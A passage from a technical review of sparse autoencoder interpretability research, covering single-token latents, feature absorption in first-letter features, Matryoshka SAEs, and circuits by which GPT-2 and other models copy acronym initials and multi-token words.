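The last three latents respond to a letter, a fragment and a byte. In GPT-2's printed vocabulary, Ļ stands for the byte 99. The curly apostrophe ’ has the UTF-8 bytes E2 80 99, so this latent probably responds mostly to the end of an apostrophe in words such as "don’t". At least three of the nine latents, then, don't represent whole words. Nine is far too few to estimate the share of such latents in GPT-2 as a whole, but the sample shows that letters and incomplete characters can have their own latents.

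### One latent or 18,700

Cho and colleagues count one single-token latent in that same layer 8. Dooms and Wilhelm, who measured something different, report that 76% of the latents, which would be about 18,700, are each activated by a single token.

Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 each vocabulary item alone, after a beginning-of-text marker, and recorded which latents activated. A latent belongs to the 76% if at least one lone token activates it, even if hundreds of others do too. When they used these results to predict which inputs activate each latent, the top token matched for 39% of the latents in this group and at least one token matched for 66%. They separately estimate that 35 to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. This is closer to what most people would mean by a single-token latent, and it agrees with the nine out of 21 in their sample.

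They attribute these latents to imbalance in the SAE's training data. Each training example is the hidden state at one token position, so a common token supplies very many similar examples. Giving that token its own latent reduces the reconstruction error on all of them. Consistent with this explanation, the SAEs reconstructed common lone tokens more accurately than rare ones.

For this to work, the hidden state has to stay similar whenever the token occurs. Dooms and Wilhelm found that it often does. They compared hidden states from ordinary prompts with the states that each vocabulary item produces alone. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match came from the prompt's last token, or a near-identical variant, more than 20% of the time.

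Cho and colleagues report that two-thirds of the single-token latents in GPT-2's first layer are for words of middling frequency, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. They suggest that words in this range are common enough to deserve a latent but not so common that context can do the work. But this range contains nine times as many tokens as the top 1,000. Dividing the latents by the number of tokens gives a different picture:

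| Frequency rank | Share of first-layer single-token latents | Latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 5.7% | about 19 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | about 24 |
| Above 10,000 | 27.8% | about 2 |

The most common tokens are nearly as likely to have a latent as the middle group, and both are about ten times as likely to have one as rare tokens. This fits the explanation based on unbalanced data fairly well.

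Dooms and Wilhelm then changed the SAE so that it would not need these latents. They added a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary item, which supplies a starting point for the reconstruction:

$$\hat{h} = W_d z + b_d + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here *t* is the current token. The dictionary now only has to represent what the context adds. Lone tokens activated fewer than 5% of the latents in these SAEs. The SAEs also reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents.

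Latents for parts of words remained. Among the first 25 latents in one of the new SAEs, two respond to the second token of a word, one to a single letter inside a Polish word, and one to pieces such as "i", "fi" and "ani". The lookup table alone cannot produce these responses, because it gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs.

### Removing a single-token latent

To test whether models use single-token latents, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time. The first selection method found almost none in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, so they used a different one, which compares a latent's direction with the embedding of every token. A latent qualifies if its highest cosine similarity is above 0.2 and the gap between its top two similarities is in the top 1% for its layer.

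This second method is unsuitable for measuring how common single-token latents are, because it can never select more than 1% of a layer. Cho and colleagues report nearly equal shares of these latents, between 0.92% and 0.99%, in six SAEs of the same size with five different activation functions. The 1% limit alone could produce this similarity, which they interpret as a sign that the activation function makes little difference.

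The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. With the first method, single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3.1 8B. With the second, they are only about twice as common, at 0.55% of all latents in Gemma and 0.27% in Llama.

For a latent with activation *z* and direction *d*, the ablation subtracts its contribution from the hidden state *h* and measures the change in the model's final score, or logit, for the latent's token *t*:

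$$h' = h - z\,d, \qquad \Delta = \text{logit}'(t) - \text{logit}(t)$$

Cho and colleagues averaged Δ over the positions where the latent was active. For comparison, they removed other latents of similar strength from the same SAE. In 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer they tested, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents. The total excludes GPT-2 because they tested only one of its layers.

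| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 97.7 |
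| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 95.5 |

Most of the effects are tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.005 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.5%. Llama 3.1 is the only model with a substantial median effect, at about 31%. The controls had a median effect of almost zero, so the difference is real, but statistical significance is a poor measure of its size.

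The choice of logit also limits what the result can show. A latent for " cheese" in an early layer is active mostly where " cheese" has just occurred. The experiment removes the latent there and checks how likely the model is to output " cheese" again as the next token. A lower logit shows that the latent's direction affects the output, but not that the model needs the latent to interpret the word, let alone to spell it.

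Some of the effect may also be geometric, since the method selects latents that point towards the token's embedding. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the single-token latents with the most closely aligned latents that had not qualified. The single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1, however, the average change was −1.91 for the single-token latents and −1.32 for the aligned controls. Alignment could explain about two-thirds of the effect in that layer, and perhaps more, because the controls were still much less aligned than the single-token latents.

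In the Gemma models, removing a latent from a late layer lowered the token's logit more, while removing one from an early layer disturbed the layers after it more. With GemmaScope on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop in logit grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Llama 3.1 did not follow this pattern. Its largest average drop was 1.83, in layer 1, and the drop had shrunk to 0.28 by layer 29.

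### Disagreement between SAE families

The recovery column shows how often the token roughly kept its rank in the layer where the latent was removed. To measure this, Cho and colleagues applied the model's output vectors directly to that layer's hidden state and ranked all tokens by score. They count a latent as recovered if its token's rank number at most doubles after the removal, with an allowance for tokens near the top.

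The LlamaScope latents recovered 96 to 98% of the time, and removing them disturbed later layers less often. Cho and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that other latents make up for the missing one. This interpretation fits poorly with the results for Llama 3.1, where the final logits fell more than in any other model. If other latents fully replaced the missing one, the logits should hardly change.

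It is also uncertain whether the SAE family causes the difference. The paper's summary suggests that LlamaScope and the other families differ on the same base model, but Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model, and the other families only on Gemma and GPT-2. The difference could therefore come from the base models.

The two Gemma models allow a fairer comparison because each has SAEs from two families, GemmaScope and BatchTopK. For 627 pairs of latents for the same token in the same layer, removing the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers nearly twice as much as removing the GemmaScope one. Paired latents can differ widely in their effect on the output. For the token "al" (as in "et al.") in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the GemmaScope latent changed the logit by −0.38, while removing the BatchTopK latent changed it by −2.72.

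The gap between BatchTopK and GemmaScope does not seem to come from their different activation functions. BatchTopK keeps only a limited number of the strongest activations, while GemmaScope's JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. When Cho and colleagues compared other SAEs of equal size on one layer, removing JumpReLU latents had a larger effect than removing latents from TopK, which also limits the number of active latents. They suspect that other differences in training explain the gap.

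The effect of removing a single-token latent also depends on how many latents the SAE allows to be active. In TopK SAEs with 25 active latents per token, removing one changed the logit by −0.152 on average, compared with −0.036 in SAEs with 100. With fewer active latents, each one probably has to account for more of the hidden state. The size of the effect therefore partly reflects the SAE as well as the model.

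### Latents from models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that if a latent responds to one word and has an obvious description, the model learned a feature for that word. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the hidden states of both the original and the randomised models.

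A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each sampled latent from the texts that activated it. It then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the latent. Its accuracy was often similar for latents from trained and randomised models, especially the larger ones. Accuracy was close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

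The control shows that the readable latents come from the token embeddings. A randomised model has learned nothing, but it still gives " cheese" the same embedding every time. Because that embedding differs from those of other tokens, an SAE can find a direction for it.

One latent in the first layer of a model with random weights and embeddings responds to the token "Pul", which "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer" share. It responds without any information about the token's letters. Its automatic description mentions words that contain "Pul", so it could easily be mistaken for a spelling feature.

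Heap and colleagues also measured how many tokens each latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents were more closely tied to individual tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate description.

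*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Automatic descriptions of these latents were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. This constraint still leaves room for learning, because a vector of length 1 that satisfies it can have a component of 0.6 in some learned direction. A stricter version fixed the weights that determine when each latent activates, and about 30% of latents still had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

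A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a feature for a token. These experiments do not cast the same doubt on the ablations, which measure changes in a trained model's output. They also cast less doubt on units that respond to many tokens with the same initial. Random embeddings of " cheese" and " chair" are no more alike than those of any other two tokens, so a unit that responds to hundreds of words that start with c but to few others is very unlikely to arise by chance.

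## First-letter features as a test of sparse autoencoders

The texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but not what it misses. Finding the misses requires a complete list of the inputs that should activate it, and for most properties no such list exists. First letters are an exception, because a short program can list the first letter of every vocabulary item that consists of letters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test hundreds of public SAEs.

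Most of these SAEs come from GemmaScope, have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and reconstruct the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. The test covers only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space.

### The best latent for each letter

Each prompt contains solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma 2 2B does this task well even for long tokens. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on the hidden states at the token in question (" dog" in this example), using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. The probes served as a reference for what an SAE could find in the same hidden states.

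Each latent has a decoder direction, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an encoder direction, a row of $W_e$ that determines when the latent is active. For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates.

No SAE did as well as the probes. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. With a low L0, the letter latents had high precision (nearly every token that activated them began with the right letter), but they missed many tokens beginning with that letter. With a high L0, they missed few but were also active on many tokens that began with other letters. Averaged over the alphabet, the F1 score was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Rare letters such as z had their best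 scores at the lowest L0.

### Feature splitting

Some misses are harmless because another latent covers the missed tokens. In one SAE for layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another on tokens that begin with a capital L. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents share a property that a smaller SAE might represent with one. The lowercase latent fires on "la" inside the Croatian word *naplaćuje* and on "li" inside the name Søli, so it responds to the first letter of the token, not of the word.

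Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with k-sparse probing. They train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that favours small weights, keep the *k* latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. If increasing *k* by one raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the added latent as part of a split. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

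### A gap at "short"

Splitting does not explain all the misses. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a feature for tokens that begin with s, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, activates instead.

Latent 1085 points only slightly towards the probe's direction for s, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on " short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 is on other s-words, so it adds about as much of the letter direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does on those words.

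Chanin and colleagues tested whether this affects the model's output by switching off the latents one at a time and measuring the logit of S minus the average logit of the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. They then removed the letter component from latent 1085's direction and switched off what remained. This had no significant effect, so the model was using the letter component and not something else about the word.

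This is called absorption. The latent for a specific word takes over the letter information, and the general letter latent does not activate. The model's hidden state at " short" still contains the letter, so the flaw is in the SAE's description of that state.

### Why training rewards absorption

Let *p* be the direction for "begins with s" and *c* the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the hidden state at " short" is *p + c*. An SAE with separate latents for *p* and *c* reconstructs this state by activating each with strength 1, for a total activation of 2.

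The SAE can instead learn a word latent with the direction

$$d = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p + c = \sqrt{2}\,d$$

This latent reconstructs " short" by itself with an activation of 1.41, while the letter latent stays at zero. Neither solution has any reconstruction error, so the penalty on total activation favours the one in which the letter latent does not activate on " short".

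Dividing by √2 keeps the direction at length 1. Many SAEs require this length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making directions longer and activations smaller. Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't fix the lengths, so the total falls from 2 to 1.

The letter latent stays silent because its encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction. If the encoder direction is *p − c*, an s-word without the *c* component gives an input of 1, while " short" gives

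$$(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

In practice the word's own component is probably much larger than the letter's. If it is eight times as large, the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the letter direction, the same as latent 1085:

| Hidden state at " short" | Total activation, separate latents | Total activation, absorption |
|---|---|---|
| *p + c* | 2 | 1.41 |
| *p + 8c* | 9 | 8.06 |

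In the second case, absorption saves nearly all of the letter latent's activation with only a slight tilt in the word latent's direction.

The proof also shows that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, so training can move towards absorption in small steps. The proof assumes encoder and decoder directions of this form, but Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

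Absorption also helps SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising activation, because it frees a latent to represent something else. A BatchTopK SAE trained on similar artificial data learned to absorb.

### How often it happens

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which all of a letter's latents, including any split ones, were silent but the probe was right. They then estimated the effect of switching off each active latent. They counted a case of absorption only if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly towards the letter direction and led the next one by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

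$$\frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}$$

The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when L0 was low. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in SAEs trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

This measure probably underestimates the rate, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the letter information or the letter latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt, so changes at the word's position no longer affect the answer.

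Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works in every layer. They add up how much each active latent contributes along the probe's direction. If *M* is the total from the letter's own latents and *A* the total from the others that point the same way, the absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

The score is zero if the letter latents account for the whole letter component. It is also zero for some other tokens on which they leave nothing to compensate for. The score picks up partial absorption but is also much more permissive. With the published settings, any active latent with a positive contribution counts towards *A*, however small its similarity to the probe, so some of the score may come from chance overlap.

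Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. On Gemma, absorption again increased with the number of latents and decreased with higher L0. In GemmaScope, it kept increasing up to a million latents, for both the 2B and the 9B model. A smaller SAE or a higher L0 therefore reduces absorption, but a higher L0 also makes letter latents less precise.

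### What a silent latent means

A property may be present even when the latent that seems to represent it doesn't activate. Someone who used latent 6510 to list the words starting with "s" in a text would miss " short", and couldn't tell this from the latent's top activations. A program can find such misses by checking first letters, but there is no comparable set of correct answers for testing a latent that seems to detect bias or deception.

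Absorption also means that a single-token latent may represent more than its label suggests. Latent 1085 looks like a feature for the word "short", but it also supplies the letter in the spelling task. To explain how the model names initials, a researcher would need the 26 letter latents and an unknown number of word latents.

Absorption may also make models harder to edit. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true initial and activating the latent for a random one. With the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, the model often gave the new letter, but its answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Editing worked better with the smaller SAEs. This is consistent with word latents still supplying the old letter, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

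### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary so that its first 2,048 latents can reconstruct the hidden state alone, and so can the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

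$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for a latent for s but not for one for " short". If the s latent does not fire on " short", the smallest reconstruction lacks the letter component, and no latent outside that dictionary can supply it, so the training loss increases.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 40:

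| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

SAEBench produces both a fractional absorption score and one for complete absorption, so 0.49 does not necessarily mean that the letter latents failed to activate on half the tokens. The gap between the two designs is still very large. The design with the better score had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train.

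Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption, which increased only slightly with more latents. These SAEs were often no better than others on the benchmark's tests when L0 was above 200. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), developers have since used a Matryoshka loss in GemmaScope 2, a set of public SAEs for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

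*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another problem, called hedging. If an SAE has too few latents for two related features, it can reduce its error by mixing some of one into the latent for the other. The paper reports training an SAE with a single latent on data in which a specific feature accompanied a general one a fifth of the time. The latent mostly matched the general feature, but it was also about a quarter as similar to the specific one. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small, so they hedge more. A latent for the letter s could then fire on " short" but contain traces of common s-words. Reweighting the five errors balances absorption and hedging better but removes neither.

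Other designs are meant to reduce absorption with less damage to reconstruction. OrtSAE, from 2025, penalises latents with similar decoder directions. In the example with *p + c*, the letter latent and the absorbing latent have a similarity of 0.71, which such a penalty should reduce. With *p + 8c* the similarity is 0.12, so the penalty would be much smaller.

*C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty meant to make latents more consistent across samples. Compared with OrtSAE and three other designs, its method has the lowest absorption and splitting, but only if Matryoshka SAEs are excluded for their poorer reconstruction. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds each latent from a pair of simpler ones that must both be active, and reports less absorption than selected baselines at an L0 of 8 to 64.

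Small differences between such designs may not mean much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. On several of SAEBench's general quality scores, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The audit left out absorption because that score diagnoses one specific failure, so the amount of noise in absorption scores is unknown. A narrow lead on absorption could be noise, though a gap as large as 0.49 to 0.05 is unlikely to be.

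Low absorption also does not guarantee that an SAE finds the right features overall. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, many of them in hierarchies, and finds that Matryoshka SAEs match the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues got the opposite result on the same benchmark. With 20 active latents, their Matryoshka SAE had an average similarity of 0.31 to the true features, compared with 0.64 for a TopK SAE. The studies differed in their training settings and in how they matched latents to features, which may explain the conflict.

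### Are first letters typical?

Absorption should be possible whenever one feature always implies another, as "Detroit" implies a US city. Bussmann and colleagues found absorption unrelated to spelling in a small transformer trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still activated on the name.

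First letters are probably close to the worst case for absorption. The token " short" begins with s in every text, while many other properties depend on context. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature in their artificial data occur without the general one 5% of the time, absorption became partial, and the general latent's activation dropped to 0.67 instead of zero when both features were present. SAEs also have many single-token latents, each of which could absorb a letter. The rates for first letters therefore should not be assumed to hold for properties such as sentiment or topic. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2, which allows a more direct comparison.

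The test results also depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in Pythia 160M, both on absorption and on other scores that need labelled concepts. They suspect that small models represent spelling and similar concepts less robustly. If so, a letter latent's failure to activate may be partly due to the model.

Treating "begins with s" as a single feature is also an assumption. The model might represent capital S and lowercase s separately, or store the initial as one of many facts about each word. An SAE with only word latents would then describe the model correctly. The ablation on " short" is evidence against that for at least one token, because the effect disappeared when the researchers removed a direction they had learned from many different s-words.

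## Tracing how models copy initials and spellings

The ablation at " short" tested a single token, in a prompt for its first letter. Acronyms allow a broader test. To continue "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with O, a model has to select the right word and produce its initial, although the prompt doesn't mention letters. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced this process in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, using GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

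### Acronyms in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 may have memorised "CEO", so the researchers built 800 prompts from random nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ". They used only nouns that the tokeniser splits after the first letter, and only acronyms that it splits into three single letters. The prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" becomes

The | ␣C | ane | ␣K | nee | ␣L | ender | ␣( | C | K

and the correct next token is L. This makes the information easy to follow but leaves out the hardest part of the task. Each initial is already a token of its own, so the model never has to retrieve a letter from inside a token such as " Chief". It does have to convert ␣L into L, which is a separate vocabulary item.

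García-Carrasco and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any other capital. The average was 2.22, which makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the most probable other capital.

To find the components responsible, they used activation patching, copying single internal values from a run on a changed prompt into the run on the original. A patch that lowers the score has replaced information the model uses. They changed three parts of the prompt separately:

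| Part changed | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | The Cane Knee Lender (CK |
| Word to abbreviate next | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK |
| Earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK |
| Letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ |

Replacing the hidden state at ␣L in an early layer with the one from the "Tandem" run lowered the score by up to 5. From layer 8 onwards, patching the final K, where the model predicts the next letter, had more effect than patching ␣L, so attention heads must have moved the letter from one position to the other. When larger models spell a word letter by letter, their attention to the word also peaks in the middle layers.

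Patching individual heads pointed to heads 8.11 (layer 8, head 11, both counted from zero), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. García-Carrasco and colleagues call these four "letter mover heads". From the last token, head 8.11 attends mostly to the initial the model has to write next. The feed-forward layers did not matter for this task, even though the larger GPT-2 Medium has neurons that respond to single letters.

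The researchers also examined the heads' weights without prompts. They passed the embedding of each capital letter through a head's value and output weights and compared the result with the output vectors. With all four heads added, a letter with a leading space mainly raised the score of the same letter without the space. The pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone.

"Letter mover" may be too narrow a name, since at least head 9.9 probably copies several kinds of token. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) mention in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this head also copies people's names in a well-known test in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

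### How the heads select the right word

At the final K, the letter movers have to attend to ␣L rather than ␣C or ␣K. To do this, they rely mainly on the letter just written. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the hidden state at that position with the one from the BJ run, the score fell considerably, whichever layer they patched.

Changing the earlier words had a smaller effect, which the researchers traced through two steps. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mostly to the tokens just before the current one, pass information about the initial K to ␣L. Heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then carry it to the end of the prompt. The model can therefore get the previous initial from either the written letter or the word, though the written letter is easier to use.

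García-Carrasco and colleagues do not explain how a K makes the heads attend to ␣L. One possibility is that a head's query at the final K matches its key at ␣L, because the hidden state at ␣L contains information about the K before it.

This cannot work for the first letter of an acronym, because the model has not written any letters yet. It must have some information about which word comes first. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, but swapping these vectors between the first and third initials hardly changed where head 8.11 attended.

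A more important source of information about position was the share of attention that each token gives to the marker that opens the text. This share is large near the start, where tokens have few earlier tokens to attend to, and generally falls further on, so later layers can use it to estimate position.

To test this, the researchers swapped how strongly the first and third initials attend to the marker, in the heads where this affected the score. When they also swapped the position vectors, head 8.11 attended on average to the third initial instead of the first. Swapping the attention accounted for most of the change. Swaps between neighbouring words had little effect, probably because their positions are so similar.

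### Eight heads on their own

The letter movers and the four heads that only pass information between positions total eight, about 6% of the model's 144 heads. To test whether these eight are enough, the researchers replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset, then restored the eight one by one. With none restored, the model failed. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the score for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, and with all eight restored, the model did slightly better than with all 144 heads intact.

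The averages still contain whatever the 800 prompts have in common, including their layout, so the averaged heads can still signal that an acronym is under way. The experiment therefore shows that eight heads are enough to choose between letters, but doesn't show whether they could also recognise an acronym without the other heads.

García-Carrasco and colleagues sorted the eight heads into three groups by role, and Haklay and colleagues tested that grouping. They assumed that heads with the same role are interchangeable, so they swapped the weights of two heads at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They summarised the results as a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The published grouping scored 0.16, while random groupings averaged −0.18. The published grouping therefore captures a real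 difference between the heads, but the best grouping proposed by an AI system scored higher, at 0.30.

Haklay and colleagues also found that one head in Pythia 160M, which earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases in ordinary text. The roles given to heads in the acronym circuit are based on one artificial prompt format, so they too may not describe what the heads do elsewhere.

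### Initials hidden inside whole words

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied a more difficult acronym. They gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Each word is a single token, as is "DAG", so the model has to retrieve three initials hidden inside the word tokens and combine them in one step. The group is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym.

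The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the feed-forward layers add to a hidden state instead of reconstructing the state itself. A latent reads the hidden state in one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{(\ell')}$$

Here $a^{(\ell')}$ holds the activations of the latents in layer ℓ′, and $\hat{y}^{(\ell)}$ is the predicted output of feed-forward layer ℓ. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph, which links the active latents to each other and to the output. The direct effect of latent *s* on latent *t* is

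$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *w* is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. To calculate it, the researchers keep all attention patterns as they were in the original run.

In the acronym graph, the three latents active on "Digital" all respond to the word "digital", in different contexts and with different capitalisation, and not to words beginning with d in general. They strengthen a group of latents at the end of the prompt that the researchers label "say D_", which makes tokens beginning with D more likely. "Analytics" strengthens "say _A", which does the same for tokens with A as their second letter. Other groups, "say DA_" and "say DAG", combine the letters.

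The graph therefore has letter latents only on the output side. On the input side, latents for particular words supply the initials, as latent 1085 did for " short". Attention heads carry the information to the end of the prompt, where later feed-forward layers amplify it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by multiplying the activations of one group of latents by −1 and measuring the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the latents for a word weakened those for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". The effect on the answer was sometimes small. For example, suppressing "say _A" made little difference until the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. That group has only one latent, while "say D_" has six.

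These tests are less demanding than they may seem because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, a direct link in the graph is almost bound to show up in the experiment when attention is held fixed. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as that of "Digital" on the answer through the letter latents. For each group, the researchers also chose the range of layers where suppression lowered the answer's logit most. The results support the graph's general outline but provide little evidence about the exact strength of its links.

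Holding attention fixed also makes it impossible to see how the model selects the words. "National" has almost no direct influence on the answer, although the model must account for the N already being there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend. The GPT-2 study traced how a model selects words, but only for initials that were already separate tokens. Neither study traces both how a model selects the words and how it extracts their initials, and both use only English acronyms.

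### Copying a token or a meaning

The matching that might lead GPT-2 from K to ␣L is already well documented in induction heads, which copy repeated text. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens w · ax · wing, and "w" occurs again later. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding "w" to the hidden state at "ax", so an induction head at the second "w" can find "ax" and raise its score as the next token. This requires the identity of the token "w" but not its spelling.

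*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls these token induction heads and describes a second type, concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The researchers looked for both types in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

One test for concept heads uses a prompt with two halves. The first half contains random tokens followed by a multi-token name. The second repeats the random tokens and stops after the first token of the name. If the name is "waxwing", the prompt ends in "w" and the model should continue with "ax". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the first half, so the model has nothing to copy.

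Feucht and colleagues took each head's output at the position just before the second "w" in the intact prompt and inserted it into the run on the corrupted one. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", and averaged the result over 1,024 names:

$$\text{concept score} = \text{average of } \big[P(\text{ax} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

At the patched position, the next token to copy is "w", which the prompt already supplies. A head that raises the probability of "ax" must carry information about more than the next token, possibly about the whole word. Heads might also copy several arbitrary tokens at once, so the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of names. The largest effects were then at most a third the size of those with names.

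For the token score, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. The heads with the highest scores on the two measures were mostly different, though a few heads do some of both kinds of copying. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", split into window · p · ane, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", the end of the word.

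### What stops working without each type

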